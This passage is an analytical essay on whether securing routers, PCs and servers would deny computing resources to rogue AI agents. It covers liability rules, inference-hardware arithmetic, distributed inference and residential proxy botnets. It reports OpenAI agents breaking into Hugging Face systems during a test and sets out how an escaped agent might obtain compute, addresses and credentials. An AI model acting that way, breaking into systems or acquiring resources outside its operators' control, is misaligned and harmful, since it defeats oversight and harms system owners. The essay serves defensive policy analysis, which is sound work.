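# Hardening hijackable devices to deny computing resources to rogue AI agents

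## The proposal and the argument behind it

Hardening means any change that makes a device harder to take over, such as a software update that closes a known flaw, a password unique to the device, a barrier between it and the rest of a network, or replacement by a newer model. Owners usually harden devices to keep criminals out. In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argued that an AI system might also use other people's machines to carry out a catastrophe, so the owners of those machines should have a strong reason to secure them. The question is whether securing the world's routers, servers and other connected equipment would meaningfully reduce the computing resources a dangerous AI agent could use.

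### Buterin's liability rule

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, responds to a criticism of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (d/acc), a programme he had set out about a year earlier. The programme aims to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves (secure software, vaccines, clean indoor air) ahead of those that help people attack, without giving more power to a central authority. Critics in AI safety replied that there might not be enough time for this, and that if AI systems far beyond human ability are only a few years off, governments also have to slow the dangerous work through regulation. Buterin found this the most compelling objection he had met, and considered what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the timeline as short as five years.

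His first answer was liability. Holding users liable fits the incentives best, because they decide what an AI does, but some of them could never pay for a catastrophe. Deployers, who offer an AI as a service, and developers, who build it, have more money. To these usual candidates he added a party he thought others had neglected, the "owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over" (by hacking, for example) while "executing some catastrophically harmful action". He argued that this would create a "very broad incentive" to secure the world's infrastructure, especially computing and biological infrastructure.

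This rule covers many kinds of owners but applies in few situations. A home camera, a data centre and a laboratory's DNA synthesiser all count as equipment. But the rule excludes a router that sends spam for a human gang, and a server on which an escaped AI runs for a year without harming anyone. Buterin gave the idea one short paragraph. He did not define what counts as catastrophic, or say whether an owner who took every sensible precaution would still pay, or how a court would divide the damages among a million owners who each contributed a tiny part. He was looking for parties "more guaranteed to be well-resourced", which describes a cloud company much better than a household with an old router. He also conceded that liability does not affect militaries and others above the law.

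Whether careful owners pay depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, people pay for harm that results from their failure to take reasonable precautions. Under strict liability, they pay for the harm an activity causes however careful they were; Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, gives blasting with dynamite as an example. According to the entry on the subject in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, the victim bears the loss where liability requires fault and the defendant took due care. So an owner who kept her router up to date would have a defence only under negligence.

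Other writers would hold different parties liable. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, would make the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full damages from either. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, places responsibility on whoever deploys the AI, on the principle that the party most capable of preventing a harm should answer for it. In *Foom Liability*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes damages that depend on how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. One condition is that the AI stole property from people other than its owner. In all of these schemes, the person whose machine the AI hijacked is a victim.

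A breach in July 2026 illustrates the contrast. During a test with few safeguards, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. Porcaro would make the model's host and user pay for the damage. If a similar break-in had been part of a catastrophe, Buterin's rule could have made Hugging Face pay as well.

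Why charge a victim at all? The best answer I-told-you-so critics of d/acc had already pointed towards is an economic one.

That label is too harsh for Nielsen, the friendliest of them. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he admired the programme but complained that it did not explain how to make safety and security relatively more profitable. Safety and security resemble public goods, in that everyone shares the benefit, so each buyer pays for too little. For example, most of the damage a hijacked router does falls on strangers, so its owner has little reason to spend money preventing it. Liability would make the owner pay for some of that damage. Buterin did not present his rule as a reply to Nielsen, but it would serve as one.

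The rule also fits the kind of defence Buterin prefers. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he wrote that defence should "armor the sheep" more and hunt down the wolves less, because hunting every wolf requires universal surveillance, which a powerful AI could turn to its own use.

To make computing power scarce, he had in mind controls built into industrial AI hardware that could cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two. He thought a cut that large could decide whether a runaway AI won or lost. He did not claim that secure equipment would deprive an AI of computing power. The case for hardening as a way to deny resources combines secure equipment with scarcity, and it's more ambitious than what he wrote about liability. He called both secure equipment and hardware controls temporary stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop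 in five years. That trend is a particular problem for denial, because each insecure machine becomes more useful to an intruder as capable models shrink.

### Botnets, agents and open-weight models

A router or a camera is a small computer. Its software contains mistakes, and some makers ship thousands of units with the same password. An intruder who gets in installs a program that contacts a server under the intruder's control and waits for instructions. The device keeps working normally, so the owner may never notice. A large group of such devices under one controller is called a botnet. If someone removes the intruder's program without also fixing the original weakness, another intruder can get in the same way.

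Four botnets that American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted in March 2026 comprised more than three million devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The Justice Department said that most were devices such as video recorders, webcams and routers, and that the operators sold access to them as a service. Someone who wants hijacked machines can therefore buy access instead of hijacking them. States use hijacked devices too. In another operation, the Justice Department acted against a network of home and small-office routers that a Russian military intelligence unit had taken over to tamper with the system that translates website names into internet addresses.

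An AI agent is a model connected to tools. The model receives a goal and produces a step, such as a command or a web request. Ordinary software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. Running the model takes processing power and memory, together called inference compute. The software needs much less of both and can run on a different machine. An agent also needs network connections to act through, and often accounts and storage.

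The model itself is a large file of numbers called parameters. Some developers keep that file private and sell access over the internet, so they can cut a customer off. Others publish it, and anyone with a powerful enough machine can download such an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that people who run a model at home get a service that can't disappear or change, keep their data private, and can adapt the model to their own purposes. He added that these advantages apply only to models small enough for consumer hardware. A dangerous agent would benefit because no company can switch the model off, but defenders can still try to deny it the hardware it needs to run.

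A rogue agent acts outside the control of its developer and operator, whatever the cause, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face breach. A criminally directed agent carries out a human criminal's instructions. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes criminals already using AI to hack in the summer of 2025.

An offender has money, a real or stolen identity, contacts in criminal markets and perhaps a good computer at home, and can rent a server. A rogue agent starts with whatever access it had when control failed. That might be very little, or it might include its developer's own data centre, which would be more useful to it than any number of routers. Once it loses that access, it has to earn or steal more, or persuade someone to provide it. Hijacked equipment therefore seems to matter more to a rogue agent than to an offender with a payment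 card, although a willing human helper would remove much of the agent's disadvantage.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument from hardening to fewer resources runs as follows:

1. Dangerous agents would depend on resources that hijacked equipment supplies.
2. They could not get these resources as easily elsewhere.
3. Hardening can shrink the pool of hijackable machines far enough and soon enough.
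4. Liability would bring that hardening about.
5. Hardened machines would resist the agents in question.

The effect of hardening on a rogue agent's resources depends on four quantities. Let *s* be the share of those resources that comes from hijacked machines, *h* the share of those machines that are hardened in time, *k* the share of hardened machines that keep the agent out, and *q* the share of its loss that the agent replaces from other sources. Its resources then fall by a fraction *s* × *h* × *k* × (1 − *q*). As an invented example, suppose that half of the resources come from hijacked machines, 60% of those machines are hardened in time, 70% of the hardened machines keep the agent out, and the agent replaces half of what it loses. None of these numbers looks hopeless for the defender, but the total reduction is only about a tenth.

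Even that estimate may overstate the benefit of hardening, because the formula assumes that the agent was already using every machine it could get. An agent that needs a thousand machines from a pool of three million loses nothing when the pool halves, unless rivals have taken the rest. Hardening constrains an agent when suitable machines are scarce, so its effect depends heavily on which machines are suitable. Servers able to run a large model may be scarce even if cheap cameras are plentiful.

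The premise about liability concerns only Buterin's chosen instrument for hardening devices. If it is wrong, governments could still pursue hardening through product rules, subsidies or orders to internet providers. But if agents can easily find the same resources elsewhere, hardening will not deny them much, whichever instrument governments use.

Buterin is most optimistic about whether secured machines would withstand attack. He expects the "endgame" of cybersecurity to favour defence, and Bankless reports that he has since championed mathematical proofs of software's correctness. He told 80,000 Hours that if attackers and developers both have excellent tools for finding bugs, developers will run them before release and ship code with no bugs left for attackers to find. He acknowledges that mainstream opinion among cybersecurity experts is less optimistic. His prediction also concerns the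 long run, and a router whose maker stopped issuing updates years ago won't benefit from better tools until somebody replaces it.

A separate argument, which needs none of these premises, is that insecure devices already cause enough ordinary crime to justify the expense of hardening them. If so, hardening is a no-regret measure, meaning that its benefits exceed its costs even if the AI danger never materialises. Buterin made a similar claim for d/acc as a whole in 2023, in a passage that Nielsen quotes, arguing that it would apply well even if worries about AI proved largely unfounded. But the argument from crime would not make the argument from AI any stronger or weaker. Nor would it favour Buterin's particular rule, which takes effect only after an AI catastrophe and so does not address the everyday crime that would justify the spending.

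### What would count as a meaningful reduction

The simplest measure of success is the number of rogue agents running. If hardening removes computing power that the agents cannot replace, fewer copies can run at once, or the same number must run more slowly or on weaker models.

A looser measure is the money, time or effort needed to keep each agent running, which hardening might raise without reducing the number of agents. A well-funded offender may tolerate a doubling of expenses, but the same increase could stop a rogue agent with no income. An offender who runs thousands of agents at thin margins might give up on some of them.

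Hardening could also make agents easier to detect and shut down. An agent that has to rent a server, rather than spread across strangers' devices, depends on a company that holds payment records, can investigate complaints and can close the account. Defenders would benefit from this even if the number of agents and their cost barely changed. But hardening could also have the opposite effect, because an agent pushed off noisy, unreliable cameras might move to a few well-connected servers in a country whose authorities don't answer requests for help.

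## What a hijacked machine gives an AI agent

The first premise, that dangerous agents would depend on hijacked equipment, is plausible for some resources and nearly false for others. The phrase "compromised compute" obscures this difference. Most hijacked devices have little computing power, and criminals want them mainly for their location on the internet, which makes a hijacked router, for example, useful for relaying other people's traffic.

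### Five kinds of resource

Every agent needs inference compute, which usually comes from a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. A gaming PC has one GPU, and a GPU server in a data centre has several much faster ones. Phones and ordinary office servers can run small models, but slowly.

An agent also needs storage, and preferably a machine from which it can restart if defenders shut it down elsewhere. A PC or an office server has room for a large model. A router has room only for small programs, but malicious programs are usually small. The main program of WannaCry, the worm that disrupted Britain's health service in 2017, took up about 3.6 megabytes. An agent's ability to persist on a machine depends as much on the owner's neglect as on storage space. People switch gaming PCs off at night, while a router can run for years without anyone looking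 at it.

A hijacked device also gives the agent an internet address and the bandwidth of its connection (how much data it can carry per second). Many websites trust a connection from a household more than one from a data centre. All the devices in a home usually share one public address, so a cheap camera supplies the same address as an expensive PC.

Stored credentials are passwords, keys and open login sessions. PCs, phones and office servers hold many of them, and sometimes also hold money in payment apps or cryptocurrency. A camera or TV box may hold only a Wi-Fi password and an account or two. A credential's value depends little on the machine that stores it. For example, an office server with no GPUs may contain the key to a cloud account that can rent hundreds of them.

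Reach means access to things that an outsider can't contact directly. Computers in an office often accept connections from one another that they would refuse from the internet, so an intruder who hijacks the office router can try to connect to them from there. Some equipment also acts on the physical world. The DNA synthesiser that Buterin's rule would cover is a poor computer, but an agent would want it for the DNA it makes.

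### Why a router cannot run a capable model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read through the model's parameters, so the maximum writing speed is roughly the rate at which memory delivers data, divided by the size of the model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of chips from phones to data centres, concludes that memory rather than arithmetic is the main constraint on both. When taking in text, the machine processes many tokens together, and arithmetic speed becomes the main limit. Agents take in a lot of text, such as web pages, program output and their own notes, so both limits matter.

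The table covers two open-weight models and three machines. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has 32 billion parameters and is about 20 GB when compressed to about four bits per parameter. Qwen3-Coder-480B has 480 billion parameters and is about 964 GB uncompressed. The router figures are round numbers for an ordinary home router, the gaming PC has one of the best consumer graphics cards, and the data-centre GPU's speeds come from *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026). The times for processing input text assume two operations per parameter for each token.

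| | Home router | Gaming PC (RTX 5090) | One data-centre GPU (H100 NVL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.5 GB | 32 GB | 94 GB |
| Memory speed | 3 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 3,900 GB/s |
| Operations per second | 10 billion | 200 trillion | 835 trillion |
| Top writing speed, 20 GB model | 0.15 tokens/s, if it fitted | 90 tokens/s | 196 tokens/s |
| Least time to take in 10,000 tokens, 20 GB model | 18 hours, if it fitted | 3 seconds | under 1 second |
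| Units needed to hold the 964 GB model | about 1,900 | 31 | 11 |

The router has a fortieth of the memory it needs for the smaller model. It could in principle download the parameters as it ran, but it would have to download all 20 GB again for every token, which takes 27 minutes on a 100 Mbit/s line. Some connected devices are far weaker than a router. The two microcontroller boards described in *Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search for Encrypted Traffic Classification on Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025) have 96 and 340 kilobytes of working memory.

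Real software runs below these limits. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) reports that three programs for running models reached 73–75% of the memory limit on an RTX 5090, which would put the gaming PC at about 67 tokens per second. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that models of seven or eight billion parameters reached only 19–31% of the limit on an H100. The data-centre chip's lead over a good gaming card may therefore be smaller than in the table, at least for small models and one conversation at a time.

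A few laptops are in the same class as the gaming PCs. By the same arithmetic, *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calculates that an Apple M4 Max, whose processor and graphics chip share one large memory, could run a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 38 GB at 10–11 tokens per second. An H100 would run it at about 90 tokens per second but costs twenty times as much.

The larger Qwen model uses only 35 billion of its parameters for each token, so it generates text faster than its 964 GB file size suggests, but the whole model still has to be in memory. Compressing it to four bits would shrink it to roughly 240 GB, which would still require eight RTX 5090s or three H100s, more than almost any household owns.

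### Moving the model, or leaving it where it is

Uploading the compressed 20 GB model over a 20 Mbit/s home line takes about 2.2 hours, and the 964 GB model takes about 4.5 days. Over a server's 1 Gbit/s connection, the same uploads take under three minutes and about two hours.

These upload times matter less than they seem to. If the model is open-weight, a newly hijacked machine can download a public copy, so the agent doesn't have to upload its parameters from a home connection. Slow uploads mainly hinder an agent whose parameters are private and can leave only through a home connection, but such an agent would more likely start in a data centre with a fast connection. Even over a home connection, a transfer of several days is an obstacle only if somebody is watching the traffic.

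Most hijacked devices don't need to hold the model, because they can exchange text with a model running elsewhere, which takes little bandwidth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a token takes 17 bits and that a group of 128 H100s receives about 85 kilobytes of text per second. A single 20 Mbit/s line could carry the input of nearly thirty such groups, ignoring overheads. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement in a laboratory network, where weak devices passed their queries to hijacked machines with GPUs.

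A router can therefore be useful to an agent, even one that uses the largest existing models. But the router doesn't run the model, so securing it wouldn't deny the agent any of the hardware that does.

### Pooling weak machines

A single router can't run the 964 GB model, but a million routers have enough combined memory to hold more than 500 copies of it. The usual way to spread a model across distant machines is to give each machine some of its layers, the stages that every token passes through in order. Each machine runs its layers and sends the result to the next.

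The 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers of about 0.3 GB each when compressed. A router with half a gigabyte of memory might just hold one layer, so the whole model would need a chain of 64 routers. The chain still has to read all 20 GB for each token, one layer after another, which takes 6.6 seconds at router speed. Sending each result to the next router takes perhaps 15 milliseconds (10 of delay and 5 of transmission), which adds about a second per token. A 500-token reply would take about an hour. If each router has a 1% chance of restarting or losing its connection during that hour, the whole chain will stay up until the reply is finished only about half the time.

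Chains can work on several replies at once, so the pool's total output would be better than this suggests. But scheduling can't increase the number of operations the routers can perform per second. At ten billion operations per second each, a million routers perform as many operations as twelve H100s, which would fit in two servers. The four botnets disrupted in March 2026 had more than three million devices, which would be equivalent to about 36 H100s by the same measure if all of them were routers like this one. An agent skilled enough to organise a million unreliable routers into a working computer could surely find an easier way to get two servers.

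Gaming PCs are a much more serious case. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes BloomBee, a system for running models across machines connected by the public internet. The paper puts home connections at 20–500 Mbit/s, hundreds of times slower than the links inside a data centre. In one test, a 30-billion-parameter model was split among three RTX 5090s, with the links limited to 20 Mbit/s. The system produced 67 tokens per second across 32 simultaneous requests, or about two tokens per second for each. At that speed, an agent's 500-token step takes about four minutes. That would frustrate a person waiting for an answer, but BloomBee is meant for jobs where nobody is waiting, and many of the tasks an agent might do are of that kind.

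Results were better with faster links. One data-centre card in California and two gaming cards in New Jersey and Canada, joined by connections of 280–643 Mbit/s, reached a combined 108 tokens per second on the same model.

The network slows these systems down. In a separate comparison using an older system, Petals, Chen and colleagues found that communication between machines took about 18% of the time inside a data centre and 57% when the three machines were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Adding machines can even reduce output. When BloomBee moved some working data into ordinary memory, so that two cards could do the job of three, output on the 20 Mbit/s links rose by 21.6%. The scheduler in *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) likewise puts each copy of a model on as few machines as possible, because each extra step adds more delay than the extra processor saves.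 Seven gaming cards in separate data centres, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between them, completed about 0.4 requests per second on a 32-billion-parameter model.

Both studies used machines whose owners were cooperating. Owners of hijacked gaming PCs switch them off, need the graphics card for a game, or wonder why the fan is running at night. The published speeds are so closer to a best case than to what a botnet would get.

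Still, most of these difficulties come from pooling, which a compressed 32-billion-parameter model doesn't need because it fits on a single RTX 5090. A botnet of such PCs would consist of independent hosts, so losing one wouldn't affect the others. Ordinary gaming PCs have smaller cards that can't hold the model, so there are far fewer suitable machines than gamers. A model like the 480-billion-parameter one would need pooling. Chen and colleagues' largest test was a 65-billion-parameter model on eight RTX 5090s in four machines. Running much larger models over home internet connections looks possible for work that can wait, but it would be slow and fragile.

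### Small models on phones

Phones are numerous, and their computing power falls between that of routers and gaming PCs. They now have enough memory to run small language models. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) measured memory use on a OnePlus 12 at about 1.3 GB for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.4 GB for a 3-billion-parameter one. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* calculates maximum generation speed by dividing memory bandwidth by model size. By that method, a flagship phone with 77 GB per second of memory bandwidth could generate at most 19 tokens per second with a compressed 8-billion-parameter model.

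Heat and battery drain are harder to get around. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran a compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model twenty times in a row on several devices, with a one-second pause between runs. An iPhone 16 Pro started at about 40 tokens per second and slowed to 24 as it warmed up. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra settled near 10, and only because the researchers kept the screen off and tuned the software to avoid overheating. With those settings, it took about 90 seconds to process a prompt of fewer than 300 tokens, although the researchers attribute most of that delay to the software. The twenty runs used 5% of the iPhone's battery and 7% of the Samsung's. An agent working around the clock would leave the owner with a warm phone that constantly needs charging.

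For comparison, a gaming laptop with a modest 6 GB graphics card ran the same model at 132 tokens per second. A Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, ran it at 6.9 tokens per second with an AI chip attached, and could sustain that speed indefinitely on less than two watts. Most TV boxes lack such a chip, but if manufacturers start putting AI chips and several gigabytes of memory into televisions and cameras, more cheap household devices will be able to run a model.

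The more important limit today is the ability of a model this small. It might sort stolen messages or pick out passwords from a file. Guan and colleagues describe even models that fill a whole GPU losing track of long tasks and writing faulty code unless elaborate software supports them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model is far smaller, so it could help an agent but is poorly suited to being one. A hijacked phone is more useful for its owner's accounts and the login codes that arrive by text message than for running a model.

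### Which resources an agent would depend on

Hijacked routers, cameras and TV boxes don't give an AI agent inference compute, so the premise is false for them. It remains unsettled for gaming PCs and GPU servers. Suppose an agent runs on a rented server and directs a million hijacked routers. The share of its inference compute that comes from hijacked machines, *s* in the previous section's formula, is zero. Securing all the routers would not reduce the number of copies of the agent running or slow them down.

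A rogue agent depends little on hijacked storage. Its notes and software take up little space, and if it uses an open-weight model, the largest file it needs is already public. An agent with private parameters could not recover from losing every copy, so it has reason to hide spares on machines with large disks, which rules out routers.

Household internet addresses are a stronger reason than computing power for an agent to hijack devices, because an agent in a data centre can't give itself one. It doesn't need one to run a model, but it may need one to disguise itself when opening accounts or imitating customers. Much of the equipment that is useless for inference works as well as any other for this purpose, which is why residential proxy services, which route customers' traffic through household connections, can use even the simplest gadgets.

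Credentials matter most to a rogue agent that starts with no money, because it can turn them into other resources. But people also give away passwords when they are deceived, and hardening the device doesn't prevent that.

A hijacked machine can give an agent reach into a specific network. If an agent is targeting a particular hospital, a rented server cannot replace a machine inside that hospital's network. Hardening that machine protects the hospital but has no direct effect on how many agents can run or what they cost. Reducing the harm an agent can do in one place may be a better reason to secure the equipment than denying compute.

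The table shows what each class of device typically supplies, with *none* meaning nothing useful for running a language model.

| Device | Inference compute | Storage and persistence | Address and bandwidth | Credentials and money | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home router | None | Small programs; often on for years | Household address | Few | Devices in the home |
| Camera | None | Small programs | Household address | Few | Home network, pictures, sound |
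| TV box | None, or a very small model | Small programs, sometimes a small model | Household address | A few accounts | Home network |
| Phone | Small models, slowed by heat | Small models | Household or mobile address | Many, including login codes | Home and office Wi-Fi, camera, microphone |
| Gaming PC | About 32 billion parameters on the best cards | Large models; often switched off | Household address | Many | Home network |
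| Office server | Small models, slowly | Large models and backups | Business address, usually a fast line | Many, sometimes cloud keys | Office network |
| GPU server | Large models | Large models and backups | Data-centre address, very fast line | Often cloud keys | Neighbouring servers |

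## Household devices as borrowed internet addresses

An agent can rent a household's internet address from a residential proxy service and appear to be a home computer without hacking one itself. Businesses use these services to compare prices or to see how their apps behave in another country, and criminals and spies use them to hide. Criminals hijacked some of the devices that supply the addresses, and hardening might remove those. But other devices supply addresses because their owners agreed to it or because somebody enrolled them before they were sold, and no security update would have prevented that.

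### From the customer to the exit node

Suppose a customer runs software on a server in Frankfurt and wants to visit a shop's website as if from Ohio. A TV box in an Ohio home runs a small proxy program, which has already connected to one of the network's relay servers and keeps that connection open. A home router usually blocks connections started from outside but allows those started by devices in the home, so nobody has to change the router's settings. The customer sends a request to the proxy company's gateway and asks for an address in Ohio. The gateway passes the request to the relay, which passes it to the TV box, and the box contacts the shop. The reply travels back the same way.

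The TV box is the exit node, meaning that the shop sees only the internet address the box shares with the rest of the home. According to Silent Push's *How Peer2Profit and Astroproxy Turn Your Bandwidth Into Someone Else's Product*, a server can't distinguish such traffic from an ordinary user's. The layers in between can be large. Lumen, a network operator that studies traffic on its own backbone, counted about 400 gateways at one provider, NetNut, and about 250 servers directing Popa, a botnet that supplied NetNut.

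An investigator who starts from the shop's records reaches the household first. The internet provider can identify the customer who had the recorded address, but that customer may know nothing about the proxy. To go further, the investigator needs records from the relay and the gateway, which may be abroad, and the account those records lead to may reveal little. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quotes the proxy-tracking company Spur as saying that anyone can buy NetNut's addresses through a reseller with a throwaway email address and $5 in cryptocurrency. NetNut's parent company says that NetNut checks who its customers are.

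Hindustan Times' *How Hackers Found a Back Door Into the American Living Room* describes a case that took years to unravel. In February 2024, Microsoft asked the internet provider Comcast about six addresses used in a break-in, which Microsoft had already linked to a hacking group in Russia's foreign intelligence service. The addresses on their own would have pointed to six American homes, but Comcast eventually found that they belonged to customers whose connections were part of IPIDEA, a Chinese-run proxy network.

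Blocking the addresses doesn't work well either, because customers rotate through them quickly. GreyNoise's *The Invisible Army*, a study of attack traffic, reports that 78% of residential addresses appeared in only one or two sessions. By the time somebody adds such an address to a blocklist, the attacker has usually switched to another. Behaviour can still reveal a proxy user. IntelFusions' *Hackers hijack 143 edge devices to resell their bandwidth* (2026) describes a case in which the logins came from homes in plausible locations, and the organisation became suspicious only because several of its users were logging in from the same home.

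### How devices join

Criminals add some devices to proxy networks by hacking them. SocksEscort, a criminal service that police in several countries shut down in March 2026, sold access to routers that its operators had infected through security flaws. Its malware targeted about 1,200 router models. The Hacker News' *Authorities Disrupt SocksEscort Proxy Botnet Exploiting 369,000 IPs Across 163 Countries* (2026) reports that the service had offered about 369,000 addresses since 2020 but listed only about 8,000 infected routers in February 2026.

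In October 2026, GreyNoise reported that somebody had broken into at least 143 storage boxes, video recorders and business servers through publicly known flaws, one of them from 2021. The intruder installed Pawns.app, a commercial program that pays people to share their bandwidth. A hijacked device may look like a willing participant to the company running such a program, so counts of consenting users probably include some victims.

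Other devices are sold with proxy software already installed. No-name Android TV boxes, which cost from $40 to $400, often promise free access to subscription channels. For Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, researchers bought several models that were common in one botnet and found proxy software already running on them. BadBox is a family of malware installed on cheap Android devices during manufacture or distribution. In *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems*, Bitsight's Valter Santos estimates that the original BadBox infected more than 74,000 devices and that later versions, including BadBox 2.0, infected millions more.

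Many devices join a proxy network through an app. A proxy company pays developers to add its software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code, to a game, a free VPN or a PDF reader. Google found more than 600 Android apps and 3,075 Windows programs with links to IPIDEA's control servers, according to heise online's *Google pulls millions of devices from IPIDEA residential proxy network*. Spur examined LG's and Samsung's TV app stores, which offer about 3,000 apps each, and found proxy SDKs in more than 42% of LG's apps and more than a quarter of Samsung's.

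It is often debatable whether these owners consented. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Synthient examined more than 20 publishers of apps containing Popa's code and saw none of them ask for permission, although newer versions of the code can request it. Many television apps disclose the arrangement in small print that the owner has to scroll through with a remote control. A child who installs a game can accept the arrangement for the whole household.

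Finally, some people enroll their own devices through apps that offer a small reward or a premium feature in exchange for unused bandwidth, as Corrons and Rubín (2026) describe in *Your IP, Their Traffic*. Trend Micro's *The Rise of Residential Proxies Appendix* says that many proxies run with the user's consent, but assumes that most of these users don't understand the risk. Their internet providers may not have agreed, since contracts often forbid reselling a connection. An enrolled phone also shares the connection of any network it joins, so a customer can turn a café's address into an exit node without the café's consent.

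Proxy companies can also operate without household devices. Santos notes that some rent blocks of residential addresses from internet companies. Their traffic still reaches websites from an address that belongs to a home internet provider, but there is no TV box or router to secure.

### Kimwolf and the way around the router

A router's firewall gives little protection once a proxy program is running behind it. In late 2025, the operators of a botnet called Kimwolf exploited this on a very large scale.

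A proxy customer is supposed to reach only the open internet through an exit node, but a gap in IPIDEA's restrictions also let customers contact the exit node itself and other devices in the same home (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Many cheap TV boxes ship with a diagnostic feature switched on that accepts commands without a password, so Kimwolf's operators could rent access to a home network and infect the boxes on it. Synthient examined exposed Android devices in IPIDEA's pool and found that 67% required no password.

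A careful owner's devices could also be infected through a visitor's phone. In an example from KrebsOnSecurity, a guest whose phone contains a proxy app joins the home Wi-Fi. While the phone is connected, the home's internet address is available for rent, and Kimwolf's operators can infect a TV box and a digital photo frame. Both remain infected after the guest leaves.

IPIDEA blamed an old testing module and closed the gap on 28 December 2025. Synthient, which had reported the problem, says that IPIDEA had no part in Kimwolf. The fix protected the boxes from one group of intruders, but many of the boxes were already exit nodes, with proxy software installed at the factory. Switching off the diagnostic feature would also have kept Kimwolf out but left the boxes in IPIDEA's pool, available to anyone who paid.

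Specialists who have studied Kimwolf disagree about who runs it. Davila, Navarrete and Santos (2026), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, trace it to Aisuru, a botnet that had attacked Linux-based devices since August 2024. In their account, the same operators began targeting Android TV boxes with separate code around August 2025. But KrebsOnSecurity had concluded in January, after research by the Chinese security company XLab, that Aisuru appeared to belong to a different group. Since specialists dispute who owns even a botnet this conspicuous, identifying one of its paying customers will be harder.

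### Counting devices that several companies sell

Proxy companies sell access to each other's devices. According to Lumen, a provider with a botnet of 500,000 devices can offer five million by reselling other providers' devices. Some companies also sell one pool under several names, and Santos lists 13 brands for IPIDEA alone. Spur attributed nearly 75% of the devices in the G3Proxy botnet to NetNut, though Lumen saw no sign that NetNut controlled it. Chiapponi, Dacier and Thonnard studied four providers and found striking similarities between two of them.

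Adding up the providers' sizes therefore counts many devices more than once. Even the size of a single network depends heavily on who measures it and what they count:

| Network | Size | Source of the figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPIDEA | Over 100 million | IPIDEA's advertising, reported by KrebsOnSecurity | Exit nodes on offer |
| IPIDEA | Nearly 10 million | Lumen | Addresses in a day |
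| IPIDEA | 2.8 million at its peak | Santos | Exit nodes active in a day, in the brands he tracked |
| Kimwolf | Over 2 million | Synthient | Estimated devices |
| Kimwolf | About 12 million | Synthient | Addresses in a week |
| Popa | Nearly 1.5 million | Lumen | Average addresses in a day |
| NetNut, including Popa | 2.3 million at its peak | Santos | Exit nodes in a day |

Kimwolf had roughly six addresses a week for every device, because internet providers regularly assign new addresses to their customers. XLab recorded 2.7 million addresses but warned that, for this reason, the number of devices was different, and it estimated the botnet at 1.8 million devices or more. Address counts can also be too low, because several infected devices in one home share an address and people switch their TV boxes off at night.

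Popa may be larger than the table suggests. Jérôme Meyer of Nokia Deepfield told KrebsOnSecurity that he saw 750,000 addresses in 24 hours on the 26 relays he could watch, out of at least 359. At the same rate, 359 relays would have over ten million addresses, but that assumes no device connects to more than one relay, which seems unlikely. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that NetNut has at least two million devices and calls such estimates extremely challenging. NetNut's parent company, Alarum, disputes that the network is a botnet and says its software only shares bandwidth and doesn't compromise the device.

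Except for those from IPIDEA's advertising, the figures in the table come from security companies that sell protection against the threat they measure. Their figures aren't necessarily wrong, and are sometimes lower than those from other sources. For example, Dutch police said that a service called ASOCKS had 17 million addresses, but Lumen had observed an average of 100,000–200,000.

Across the whole market, Lumen counts nearly 20 million distinct addresses a day in more than 30 networks that it considers malicious. Muncaster (2026), in *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*, reports the same number for the United States alone, citing the Digital Citizens Alliance, an advocacy group. The two figures could be compatible if the American estimate covers a longer period or includes consenting users, but otherwise one of them is badly wrong.

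### Who the customers are

In seven days of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 of the threat groups it tracks using addresses it had listed as IPIDEA exit nodes, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *No Place Like Home Network* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* quotes the report as saying that the groups included some from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, and that some were breaking into companies' online software or trying common passwords on many accounts. In one week of June, Google saw 316 groups using suspected NetNut exit nodes.

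Google had matched addresses, which is weaker evidence than sales records. An address can belong to several networks at once, so some of the 550 groups may have bought access to it from another company. Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026) quotes Google as saying that overlapping exit nodes make definitive measurement and attribution hard. But Google can count only groups it already tracks, so the number of criminal groups using IPIDEA that week may well have been higher than 550, even if a few on Google's list were another company's customers.

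### How much of the supply is malware

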